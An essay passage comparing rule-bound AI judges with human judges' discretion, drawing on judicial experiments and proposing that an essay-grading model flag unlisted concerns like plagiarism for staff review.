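One reading is that the judges made mistakes. Two defendants with the same legal claim should not get different results because one is more likeable, and parties can't plan their affairs if the law a judge will apply is close to random. The written reasons also don't mention the defendant's likeability, so an appeal court can't see its influence and correct it. On this reading, an AI judge that keeps to the law is an improvement.

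The other reading is that the judges were wiser than the rules. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner develops this view. Judges have always drawn on experience and social context as well as rules, and they work within institutions that respond to political and social pressure. A language model learns from published opinions, which give the official reasons for judges' decisions, so it may have learned a version of judging that real judges do not practise. Posner points out that students are also rigid about rules, and asks whether anyone would want students to be judges.

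The comparison with students is less damaging than it sounds. Students make poor judges partly because they know little law and have seen few cases, but neither shortcoming explains why it would be wrong to ignore a defendant's charm. The judges' departures from the law are also hard to attribute to compassion, because Klerman and Spamann also varied how sympathetic the two sides were in the accident case and found no evidence that it affected the outcome.

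Klerman and Spamann report in their 2021 working paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. If the cap applied in about half the cases, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right about half the time, so this habit alone could produce a figure close to 52%. Those judges may have thought the cap unjust, or misread a difficult area of law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran also allow that some apparent errors under the looser standard may have been legitimate uses of the discretion it gives.

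Neither experiment tests the strongest argument for discretion. The researchers deliberately varied facts that should not have mattered, so a judge who responded to them could only go wrong. Testing the argument would require cases containing a fact that lawmakers had overlooked and that most people, on reflection, thought should change the result. A formalist judge would fail such a test by design. We can't infer how human judges would do from their reaction to a sympathetic defendant.

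### Reporting a consideration without acting on it

A plagiarised essay can be accurate, well argued and clear. If the foundation's list doesn't mention authorship, a judge who keeps to it must give such an essay a high mark. One compromise is to let the judge report an unlisted consideration without acting on it. The model would mark the three listed criteria, note separately that the essay closely matches a published one, and let a member of staff decide what to do.

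The judge first has to notice the problem. The security reports suggest asking it an explicit question, such as whether anything outside the criteria might affect the decision, because judges without one missed many omissions. The judge then has to keep what it noticed out of the marks. GPT-6.1-sol could withhold a verdict when told to, but marking clarity fairly after spotting plagiarism is probably harder. Instructions to disregard race or gender often fail for a similar reason. It would be safer to have one copy of the model mark the essay and another look for unlisted considerations, without either seeing the other's work.

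The amount of extra work for staff depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 essays are plagiarised, and the second copy flags 9 of them along with 2% of the honest ones. Staff would have to check about 29 essays, which is manageable. If it flagged 20% of the honest ones, they would have to check more than 200, and might stop taking the flags seriously.

Cases that the listed criteria don't settle are also good candidates for human review. Pan and colleagues took a collection of human comparisons of AI answers and applied a rule that gave four criteria equal weight and named a winner when the lead was large enough. A different reasonable weighting could have overturned about 8% of the rule's verdicts, and these included 54% of the verdicts that contradicted the person's own overall choice. A reviewer who read only those cases would therefore see more than half of the rule's errors,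 though the researchers did not test how many a reviewer would correct.

Human review brings back some of the discretion that the list was meant to remove. A staff member who learns that an essay comes from a famous school may be more forgiving of it. The foundation can limit this by deciding beforehand what a report may lead to. It might allow staff to disqualify an essay or send it to a new reader, but not to change a mark themselves. They should also have to record their reasons. Similarly, a human judge could apply the law but state in writing that it seems unjust in this case, which would at least give an appeal court or a legislature something to respond to.

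The foundation can also learn from reports what to add to its list. Asgari and colleagues found that a model's own revisions need checking before anyone adopts them. They tested each proposed change on labelled examples and protected the checks learned from earlier labels. On new systems, these safeguards kept 9 of 10 series of revisions within five points of the original checklist's performance. Without them, the revisions would have drifted.

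Some additions to the list should wait until the next round of applications. Even if the reports show that the list undervalues originality, this year's applicants wrote their essays for criteria that did not mention it. A rule against plagiarism need not wait, because applicants could reasonably be expected to know that the essay had to be their own.
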